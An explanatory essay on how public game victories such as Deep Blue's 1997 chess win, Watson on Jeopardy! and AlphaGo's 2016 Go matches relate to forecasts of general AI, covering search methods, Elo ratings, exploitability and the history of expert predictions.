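# How public game milestones distort forecasts of general AI capability

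## What a game victory measures and what a forecast asks

A game milestone is a publicly announced result in which an AI system first reaches or beats a human standard in a game. The two best known are from 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol in a Go match. AI researchers have tested their ideas on games since the field began, partly because the rules are exact and the score is hard to dispute. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviewed press coverage and research papers on three decades of such wins and found a tendency to move from success in one game to speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would beat humans at most or all tasks. The paper acknowledges that its examples were not a statistical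 sample.

A match shows whether one system can beat particular opponents at one game under particular conditions. A forecast of general AI estimates when machines will do most of what people can do. This estimate is called a timeline, and is usually a probability distribution over dates.

Forecasters word that question in quite different ways. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked about machines that, unaided, can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined answers of 1,714 researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about a system that is on sale, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional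 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used another threshold, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

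None of these definitions mentions chess or Go, and forecasters can change their minds without a game result. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts sharply in November 2026. They now think AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their reason was an outside estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI.

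Forecasting a timeline from a game victory requires assuming that whatever won the game will also be useful elsewhere. That assumption is usually reasonable for people. Someone who plays Go at championship level could adapt to a board of another size, or play to lose if asked, and would probably be passable at chess. Canaan and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks on the habit of inferring broad competence from a single performance. They also cite the psychologist Gary Marcus on why this habit misleads people about game-playing systems, most of which cannot make those adjustments without further training.

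Social scientists would call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It affects ordinary AI benchmarks too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on two tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, often agreed no better than rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. A test's label is therefore a poor guide to what the test isolates. But the same correlations mean that a language model's score on one capability test gives some information about its scores on others. We cannot compute such a correlation for a program that can only play Go, because it cannot take the other tests.

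### How a program plays

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the older game programs as having two parts, a search function that looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function that scores how good each position is. Alan Turing proposed this design for chess in the early 1950s, and Deep Blue still used it. In minimax search, the program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Alpha-beta pruning refines this by skipping any line of play that provably cannot change the choice. In the strongest chess engines of this type, human experts designed the features that the evaluation function counts, such as material, king safety and pawn structure.

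The method worked poorly for Go, which offers far more moves at each turn and for which nobody managed to write a good evaluation function. Progress came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play and deliberately leaves others unexamined. Plaat recalls how strange this seemed to researchers trained on minimax, who had learned to check every move because one that looked harmless might set up an attack many moves later. Programs remained weaker than the best humans for another ten years, until DeepMind added neural networks.

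AlphaZero, a later and simpler relative of AlphaGo, shows how the pieces fit. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it a single network that takes a board position *s* and returns two things:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

Here **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move, and *v* is an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search uses both to run many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. Then it plays a move that the simulations chose frequently. A Go program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines in this way before each move, and more visits generally mean stronger play. Because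 the network makes the search selective, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine.

The network starts with random settings and learns by self-play, playing games against copies of itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that *v* comes closer to the actual result and **p** comes closer to the moves the search preferred. The search looks further ahead than the network can alone, so copying its choices improves the network, and a better network improves the next round of search. With 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

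Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and in that sense the method was general. But they trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the copy trained on chess could play only chess. The result is therefore better evidence about how widely the training method applies than about how much any one system can do.

### What a rating summarises

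Players and programs usually get their strength expressed as an Elo rating, a system first devised for chess. If player A has rating R<sub>a</sub> and player B has rating R<sub>b</sub>, A's expected score in a game between them is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R<sub>b</sub> − R<sub>a</sub>)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Suppose A has 2,000 points and B has 1,800. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and E comes to about 0.76, so A should take roughly 76 points from every hundred games. After each game the winner gains points and the loser gives them up, more of them if the result was an upset.

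The formula uses only differences between ratings, so *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that adding 500 points to everybody would change no prediction. Its experiments used small boards of the game Hex, where a perfect player exists and can serve as a fixed zero. Full-sized chess and Go have no such player, so a rating there summarises results against a pool of opponents and depends on the peculiarities of that pool.

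The formula also assumes that strength is transitive. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. When C usually beats A instead, as in rock-paper-scissors, the pattern is called non-transitivity. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that in such cases the ratings still settle around definite values, but that these values depend on who plays whom. Suppose A beats B in 75% of games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. If all pairs meet equally often, all three end up with the same rating. If A and C never meet, A settles about 191 points above B, and B about 191 above C. The formula then gives A a 90% chance against C, when the true figure is 25%. The ratings would not reveal the mistake until A and C played each other.

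### The opponent who looks for the weakness

Ratings and match scores measure average-case strength, which is how well a system does against the opponents or tasks it usually meets. Worst-case strength is how well it does against an opponent chosen or trained to find its weaknesses.

In game theory, exploitability is an exact measure of how a player's strategy does in the worst case, against an opponent who knows the strategy fully and plays the best possible counter-strategy, called the best response. It equals the best response's expected payoff minus the value of the game, which is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the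 time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, the average loss per round to an opponent who always chooses paper. Only a player who mixes all three equally has an exploitability of 0.

Nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability exactly, because finding the best response means working through the whole tree of possible games to see what the program would do in each position and how best to exploit it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls this calculation barely feasible for a simple two-player form of poker with about 10^14 decision points. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions. The value of Go under perfect play is also unknown, but that is a smaller obstacle because the two sides' values cancel when one adds the program's exploitability as Black to its exploitability as White.

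Researchers can train an opponent against the fixed program and measure how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. A failed attempt proves much less, because a better-trained opponent might have succeeded. An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one particular opponent, and it need not play the game well otherwise. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial policies that beat KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, but lose to human amateurs.

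Even an exact measure of exploitability would give an incomplete picture of a system's strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a perfectly informed opponent beats both every time, even though the first is clearly the better player. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning line, which seems more useful for a system that people intend to deploy.

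Self-play does not guarantee that a program will play well in the worst case, even though the program trains against an opponent that is also being trained to win. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and real training probably removes the weaknesses that are easy to find. But real training stops far short of the ideal, and the opponents are all versions of the same program, so a weakness that none of them exploits can survive any number of games. Other kinds of training carry no guarantee either. When Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train an agent on Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, two small games of hidden information, the agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who moves at random.

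### Four ways a demonstration can be narrower than its headline

A restricted demonstration is a public test run under narrower rules, inputs or opponents than the full task in its headline. Canaan and colleagues give examples of each of the main kinds:

- The rules. When the company OpenAI first fielded a team of programs in the video game Dota 2, the players could choose from only a reduced set of characters, and each had an invulnerable courier to carry items, where the normal game gave a whole team one vulnerable courier.
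- The inputs. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, could at first observe the whole map at once, apart from areas hidden from any player. A human has to move a camera around to see it.
- The opponents' time to prepare. Kasparov complained that he had not had access to Deep Blue's earlier games. IBM's team, meanwhile, had prepared openings with him in mind, though by their own account none of that preparation came up in the 1997 match.
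- Outside help that engineers built in. Deep Blue drew on a stored database of opening moves and endgames, and on an evaluation function that human experts had shaped. AlphaZero had none of that, but its designers still gave it the rules and the tree search.

Canaan and colleagues count seven dimensions of fairness, including computing power, emotion and common sense, and not all of them favour the machine. For example, common sense tells a person playing an unfamiliar game to avoid a fire but not a coin. They conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine more or less equivalent to a human. A forecaster doesn't need such a high standard, because for a timeline it matters less whether the contest was fair than whether the system did the task that the headline describes. Canaan and colleagues also observe that researchers usually remove restrictions after a first success, so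 a narrow win can be an early sign of a broader one.

How much any of this should move an estimate is a matter for Bayes' rule. In the odds form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out, for two rival hypotheses A and B and a new piece of evidence E,

posterior odds of A to B = [P(E given A) / P(E given B)] × prior odds of A to B

The prior odds are what one believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what one should believe afterwards. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Let A be the hypothesis that general AI arrives within fifteen years and B the hypothesis that it takes longer. A spectacular win that was equally likely under both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however few people expected it. Restrictions tend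 to push the ratio towards 1, because a system might well pass an easier test under either hypothesis. The rule does not supply the two probabilities, so people have to judge them, and they can disagree about them even when they agree on every detail of the match.

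## Deep Blue and Watson: two early tests of the step from a game to general ability

For much of the twentieth century, it was reasonable to think that a machine would need general intelligence to master chess. Strong players seemed to rely on judgement and imagination, and nobody knew how to find good moves without them. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

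Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years in a 1957 speech by Simon, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes at length. Computers would win the world chess championship (unless the rules barred them), prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics found to have real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Simon and Newell also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future." They admitted that they had very few working programs to go on, and the chess programs of the day played only rudimentary chess.

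Simon and Newell's chess prediction was thirty years out. In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon where he had published it. In their email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is generous, because a ten-year forecast that takes forty years is wrong about the timing, even if it was right that a computer could do it. Simon and Newell had also offered chess as one sign of a general advance, but Deep Blue, the machine that eventually won, could only play chess.

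The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a different sort of prediction in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, and might announce that they were bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He called this speculation, but a program that beat everybody and could only play chess would refute it.

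Before Deep Blue or Watson existed, there was already some reason to doubt that a machine's skill at a game indicated general ability. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. If he was right, a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, and chess was a poor test of general ability.

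### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue grew out of a project that Feng-hsiung Hsu started in 1985 as a student at Carnegie Mellon University. IBM took it over in 1989. Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* describes the machine that played in 1997 as a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 16 purpose-built chess chips on each node. Together the 480 chips examined about 200 million positions a second. Each chip had its own circuits for generating moves, controlling the alpha-beta search and scoring positions.

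The chip scored each position in two stages. A quick evaluation took one clock cycle and covered the most important terms. If that score showed that the position could not affect the choice of move, the chip stopped there. Otherwise it spent about 11 more cycles evaluating finer features, one column of the board at a time. Hsu's team tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and set the weights largely by hand, with help from grandmasters such as Joel Benjamin.

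Deep Blue was not a modern learning system, although its team used a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games to guide its openings. WUFT's anniversary article *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago* (2026) makes it sound like a learning system by saying that it trained on every game Kasparov ever played.

Deep Blue and Kasparov first met in Philadelphia in February 1996, when most experts still favoured the champion. The grandmaster Michael Rohde told NPR that the computer could see all the possibilities but had great difficulty judging whether one position was slightly better than another. Kasparov lost the first game, becoming the first reigning champion to lose to a computer at normal tournament speed, but won the match 4–2. IBM redesigned the chip for the rematch, which was held in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, again over six games under tournament time limits. Kasparov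 won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth in 19 moves, giving Deep Blue the match 3½–2½. Hsu's slides on the system's performance report 78 million web hits and a rise in IBM's share price the next day.

Six games are too few to show whether Deep Blue or Kasparov was the better player. In the Elo formula, Deep Blue's score of 3½ points out of six corresponds to an advantage of about 58 rating points. But if we treat the games as independent, the standard error on its average score of 0.58 per game is about 0.14, so its true average could easily have been below 0.5.

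Kasparov's own decisions also mattered a good deal. He resigned the second game in a position that analysts later found he could have drawn. One of Deep Blue's moves in that game seemed to him too subtle for a computer, and he suggested that a human had intervened. In the sixth game he chose a dubious opening because he didn't expect a computer to give up a knight without a concrete gain, but Deep Blue gave up the knight. In 2016 Kasparov said that reviewing the match for a book had lowered his opinion of his own play and of Deep Blue's, and raised his opinion of the team that built it.

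The match was still a good guide to where computer chess was heading. Programs on ordinary desktop computers won decisive matches against top players in 2005 and 2006. Fischer (2026) notes in *30 years ago* that even programs on phones now play better than the best humans.

### What the win did to the old belief

In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match but before the rematch, the computer scientist Ernest Davis considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved by a program that could already beat almost anyone and might soon beat everyone. Deep Blue could only produce a next move "of extraordinary quality". It could not learn, explain what checkmate was, or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

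Someone who believed in 1979 that only a general intelligence could win at chess would have had to treat a champion program as near-proof that general AI had arrived. The same person should have given almost no chance to a champion program that could only play chess. When one appeared, they should have dropped their belief about chess, and with it their reason for changing their forecast of general AI.

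Not all popular accounts followed this logic. A 2026 WUFT headline still describes the match as "paving a path for AI dominance", and the article opens by treating the match as the answer to whether a machine could outthink the best human mind. Hsu's extrapolations were much more modest. He thought a few of his chips in a PC might be enough to beat Kasparov, and he wondered whether shogi should come next.

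After the first match, Hofstadter changed his mind about chess rather than about machines, telling *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asked in a 2013 magazine profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, adding that he had learned nothing from it about how people play. Another passage of the profile, which appears in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), attributes the win to brute force, since Deep Blue could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second and Kasparov only a few dozen.

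That is a fair complaint from someone who studies human thought, but it doesn't settle much for a forecaster. A machine can do a job without doing it the way people do. A better reason to discount Deep Blue is that its method needed exact rules, a complete list of legal moves and a hand-written way to score the results, and most human work comes with none of these. (Hofstadter did become much more alarmed about AI by 2023, but because of language models.)

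### Playing against the computer's habits

Davis thought Hofstadter was still right about something deeper. In Davis's view, Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step outside the game, work out Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploit them, which Deep Blue could not do to him.

Players called this anti-computer chess, and it usually relied on the horizon effect. If a program searches ten moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, its search will not find a threat that takes fifteen to develop, and only its evaluation function can detect the danger. So a human could avoid sharp exchanges, where the computer calculated better, and slowly build an advantage. Kasparov did this in the last game of the 1996 match. By the end, Deep Blue's pieces were stuck in a corner with almost no useful moves. Fischer writes that at times in that match Kasparov made Deep Blue look like "little more than a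 competent beginner".

Hsu knew about the problem from Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, which played at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in matches. It met each tournament opponent only once, whereas a human grandmaster in a serious match had time to learn from the machine's mistakes and exploit the same weakness repeatedly. Hsu therefore designed Deep Blue for worst-case strength. He included evaluation terms to deal with every known computer weakness and left connections for external programmable hardware so that the team could patch any new ones that appeared.

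It seems to have helped. In the third game of the rematch, Kasparov opened by moving his queen's pawn one square, an unusual start meant to take Deep Blue out of its stored openings, but he only drew. He later wrote that while playing anti-computer chess he was also playing "anti-Kasparov chess", because the style did not suit him either.

The tactics worked on other programs for some years. In Bahrain in 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, won two games against the program Deep Fritz by playing patiently for a long-term advantage, though he lost two others and the match ended 4–4. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then one of the strongest programs, in an online blitz game that ran to 271 moves. He gave up some material and locked the position. Rybka's evaluation showed it ahead, and it opened the position to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, which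 let Nakamura win.

Such wins became rare as programs searched deeper and judged long-term factors better. But the wins had already shown that a program could be stronger than nearly every human player and still have a weakness that opponents could exploit repeatedly.

### Watson on Jeopardy!

IBM's next famous contest looked more like ordinary intellectual work, because the clues were in English and could be about almost anything. In February 2011 its Watson system played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions. The host reads out clues, many with puns or indirect hints, and contestants press a buzzer for the chance to respond. Over two games Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600.

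Watson had no internet connection. For each clue, it searched a large store of encyclopedias, news articles and other text for possible answers, scored them by many methods, and combined the scores into one confidence estimate for each answer. It buzzed if the highest estimate was high enough.

The contest restricted the inputs Watson had to handle. Watson could not see or hear, so it received each clue as text when the clue appeared to the other players, and the producers left out clues that used pictures or sound. These restrictions did not always help Watson. At one point it gave the same wrong response as Jennings because it had not heard him.

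The buzzer probably mattered more. Contestants who press before the host has finished are locked out for a fraction of a second, so people try to anticipate when he will finish from the rhythm of his voice. Watson instead received an electronic signal, and a mechanical plunger pressed its button within about a hundredth of a second. A person could beat that by timing the press perfectly, but not reliably. Since all three players knew the response to many of the clues, the final scores partly measure who buzzed first and exaggerate the gap in knowledge.

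Even so, Watson's result was less narrow than Deep Blue's. Watson had no list of legal moves, and the topics were not known in advance. But it made mistakes that no champion would make. Under the category "U.S. Cities", it answered a clue about Chicago's airports with "Toronto".

### From the quiz show to cancer treatment

IBM presented medicine as Watson's next great use. Watson was meant to read the medical literature and a patient's records, then suggest treatments to the doctor. One of the most prominent partners, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, began work on an adviser for cancer doctors in 2012 and announced it the next year as part of a campaign to end cancer.

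MD Anderson never put the system into routine use. Auditors from the University of Texas, which runs the hospital, reported in late 2016 that the project had cost about $62 million. They criticised how the hospital had awarded contracts and approved payments, but said they were not judging the science.

IBM also developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In 2018 the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. In one test case, the system suggested treating a hypothetical patient who was already bleeding badly with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. STAT reported no harm to real patients. According to the documents, the developers had trained the system on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records.

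In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion, well below the roughly $4 billion IBM had spent buying health-data companies.

Watson failed in medicine for several quite different reasons, some of them technical, though people often tell it as one story. Most *Jeopardy!* responses are a short name or title, IBM had many thousands of old clues with official answers to train and test on, and Watson could stay silent when unsure. In cancer care, patient records are full of abbreviations and gaps, good doctors may disagree about the treatment, and the evidence changes from month to month. Choosing a treatment therefore required judgement, which Watson's skill at finding well-documented facts did not supply.

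Other causes had to do with data and management. Training on a handful of invented cases would have hampered almost any learning system, so the bad recommendations do not show how well the same methods would have done with good records. MD Anderson changed its electronic records system during the project, and the pilot did not work with the new one. The sale is even weaker evidence about the methods, because much of what IBM sold was data and software from companies it had acquired, which it could have sold whether or not its quiz-playing methods were sound.

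The Watson name adds to the confusion because IBM used it for a range of products, many of which shared little with the machine that won *Jeopardy!* on television. Katz's *Beyond Deep Blue*, for example, describes the winning machine as also automating tasks and creating recipes. The quiz show did not test the products that buyers were offered.

### First steps, and tasks that stop counting

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, described a "first-step fallacy": the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so more work of the same kind will get there. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Expecting Watson to progress from a quiz show to cancer care relied on the same assumption.

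The comparison is a good warning, but it works only because we already know that climbing trees doesn't lead to the moon. In 1957 Simon and Newell mentioned a computer that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Around that time Arthur Samuel of IBM was developing a checkers program that improved partly by playing against itself. Anyone who called this a first step towards mastering chess and Go would have been right, since AlphaZero later mastered both through self-play, with a neural network and far more computing power. But a sceptic in 1957 could not have told from how well the program played checkers that its method would lead to this.

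A forecaster can ask which part of a winning system would be useful for the next task. For Deep Blue, it was mostly fast search, because the chips and evaluation terms were specific to chess. Watson's way of gathering and weighing text looked easier to apply to other tasks, so it was reasonable to try it in medicine, but success was not likely enough to promise.

The opposite mistake, known as the AI effect, is to decide after every success that the task never needed intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this as a regular feature of the field. Rodney Brooks similarly complained that people dismiss a system as mere computation as soon as they understand how it works.

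The standard example is chess, which Go replaced after 1997 as the game thought to need real intuition, until AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Deep Blue's win also inspired Arimaa, a game played with a chess set that allows up to four steps in a turn, so that a computer has far more possibilities to search. Programs beat the best human players at Arimaa in 2015. Dreyfus had encountered an early version of the problem. In 1965 he emphasized how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT.

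Hofstadter had good reason for his second thoughts about chess, even though they resemble the AI effect. He had said in advance what else a champion program would be able to do, and Deep Blue could not do it. Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate are also useful because they test understanding separately from winning. Language models can now answer questions like these and talk about poetry. Anyone who held such failures against Deep Blue should count this as progress.

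## AlphaGo in 2016: the win said to be ten years early

After Deep Blue's win, critics predicted that no program would ever challenge the best Go players, as Feng-hsiung Hsu recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). In January 2016 DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In its January announcement, DeepMind described the feat as one that people had thought was at least a decade away, and others went on to repeat that description.

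### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo was more complicated than its successor, AlphaZero, and learned first from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages of training. First, a policy network learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted 57% of them correctly, against 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Finally, a value network learned to estimate the winner from a position. The team took each of its training positions from a separate self-play game, because a network trained on whole human games had memorised the results instead of learning to judge new positions.

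During a game, AlphaGo's search repeatedly followed the move *a* in position *s* with the highest

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is how often the search has tried it. A move that people would rarely play therefore starts with a very small bonus, and the search seldom tries it unless its first simulations go well. At the end of each line of play, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game.

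The network that imitated people was better at choosing which moves to search than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

Without any search, the self-play policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations a move. This may be the most telling result in the paper, but the headlines left it out. Learned judgement could evidently replace a lot of calculation, which nobody had managed in chess at Deep Blue's level. AlphaGo still contained some hand-made Go knowledge, such as a routine for reading ladders, a common capturing sequence.

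### The two matches

Fan Hui was the European champion and a 2-dan professional, on a scale where 9-dan is the highest rank. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, he played the program behind closed doors at DeepMind's office in October 2015. He chose the conditions, which were five formal games with an hour per player plus extra time, and five informal games at 30 seconds a move. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, so the official score is 5–0, but the combined score of 8–2 is a better guide to the difference in strength.

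The match with Lee took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. It was hardly a restricted demonstration, since it was played on a full board under ordinary Chinese rules, with two hours each plus extra time. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. His main disadvantage was in preparation, because he could study the Fan Hui games, but DeepMind had kept improving the program since then. By the company's later figures, AlphaGo's rating rose by about 600 points between the two matches, enough for the March version to beat the October one about 97% of the time.

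AlphaGo won the first three games. In the second, its 37th move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's, unusually far from the edge of the board. In the anniversary essay *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee took 15 minutes to reply, according to ITPro's *A definitive preview of the AI era*. AlphaGo's policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand.

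Hassabis calls move 37 "incredible foresight", which probably credits AlphaGo with too much. The program needed only a good estimate that the stone would help, and enough search to override what it had learned from human games. It did not have to work out the position a hundred moves ahead. The move is still good evidence that AlphaGo could go beyond imitation.

Lee was behind in the fourth game when, at move 78, he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre. AlphaGo's network had rated this move about as unlikely as move 37. AlphaGo answered badly, and DeepMind reported that the program's estimate of its chances of winning stayed high for several more moves before falling sharply. AlphaGo then made some clearly bad moves and resigned. Professionals later concluded that Lee's move would have failed against a correct reply.

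AlphaGo may have missed Lee's move 78 in game four because its search formula gives very few simulations to a move with a tiny prior probability, *P*. The same selectivity made the program strong in ordinary positions. We can't tell from one game whether Lee had found a weakness he could exploit again, and he lost the fifth game.

AlphaGo's loss in game four left some doubt about whether people could still win. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reports having given AlphaGo a 90% chance of getting through 2017 without losing to a human. Looking back, he thought this had been an easy prediction, though perhaps not an obvious one after that loss. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

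### Who had said ten years?

Silver and colleagues cite works from 2000, 2002 and 2014 for the statement that a win was at least a decade away. The first two, by Jonathan Schaeffer and Martin Müller, are too old to show what experts expected in 2015. Schaeffer and Müller returned to the subject shortly before AlphaGo, in *Go-bot, Go* (2014), written with Kishimoto. The three wrote that progress had slowed in the past few years and that programs would "eventually" match the best humans, but they gave no date.

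For *The Mystery of Go* (2014), an article in *Wired*, Alan Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom said, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he didn't like making predictions. Levinovitz thought even that might be too optimistic. Coulom was as well informed as anybody, but his estimate was only one person's guess, and he gave it reluctantly.

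Other people had given quite different dates:

- In 1997 *The New York Times* suggested that it might take a hundred years or more, in a passage that *Notch one more for computers* quotes.
- In 2007 Hsu wrote that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years. He expected it to use Deep Blue's brute-force method on hardware up to a million times faster. He was right about the date and wrong about the method, since AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue.
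- In 2008 Bob Hearn made a rough calculation on a mailing list, under the heading *How long until a computer beats a pro*. The program MoGo seemed to need four times the computing power, or about four years of hardware progress, for each extra stone of strength. It was about eight stones short of a professional, which implied 32 years, or 2040.
- In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years.
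- In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had just essentially solved a form of poker, gave it five years at most.

The last two come from *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay that Brundage published between the two matches. He found no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go, and thought the claim that the win came ten years early rested on selected quotations. A large survey of AI researchers followed in 2016, after the match with Lee. Brundage estimated that Yamashita's forecast was off by one year.

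Yamashita's forecast is impressive, but it doesn't show that extrapolating from data would always have given the right date. Brundage acknowledges that progress slowed after 2011, so the same calculation in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Hearn also extrapolated from data and missed by about 24 years, partly because he projected only the gains from faster computers. Yamashita projected playing strength, which also reflects better methods.

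The longer record of Go programs is just as hard to turn into a date. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, a page by the forecasting group AI Impacts, Grace (2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, starting before 1987 and ending with the Ke Jie match in 2017. She warns that the early ratings are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

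Progress was also uneven. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors hardly helped from about 2000 to 2006, because Go programs had no good way to use them. Monte Carlo tree search changed that, and neural networks brought another jump from late 2014. A champion program would have looked decades away on a line fitted to the flat years but quite close on one fitted to the years after 2006.

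### How hardware and staff moved the date

A researcher who had only a vague impression that Go was very hard would have been surprised by a win at almost any date. That surprise mostly reflects inattention to the trend and is weak evidence that the trend broke. This does not explain the forecast by Coulom, whose own work had contributed to the trend. But forecasting when a problem will be solved includes guessing who will work on it, and before AlphaGo most Go programs had come from individuals or small teams.

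DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two working on a rival program that also used neural networks. Brundage reports that game-AI specialists at a gathering about a year earlier had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

DeepMind also used far more hardware than anyone else. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo with different numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that ran its networks, and rated Fan Hui at 2,908. The last column applies the Elo formula to those ratings.

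| GPUs | CPUs | AlphaGo's rating | Expected score against Fan Hui |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 27% |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 47% |
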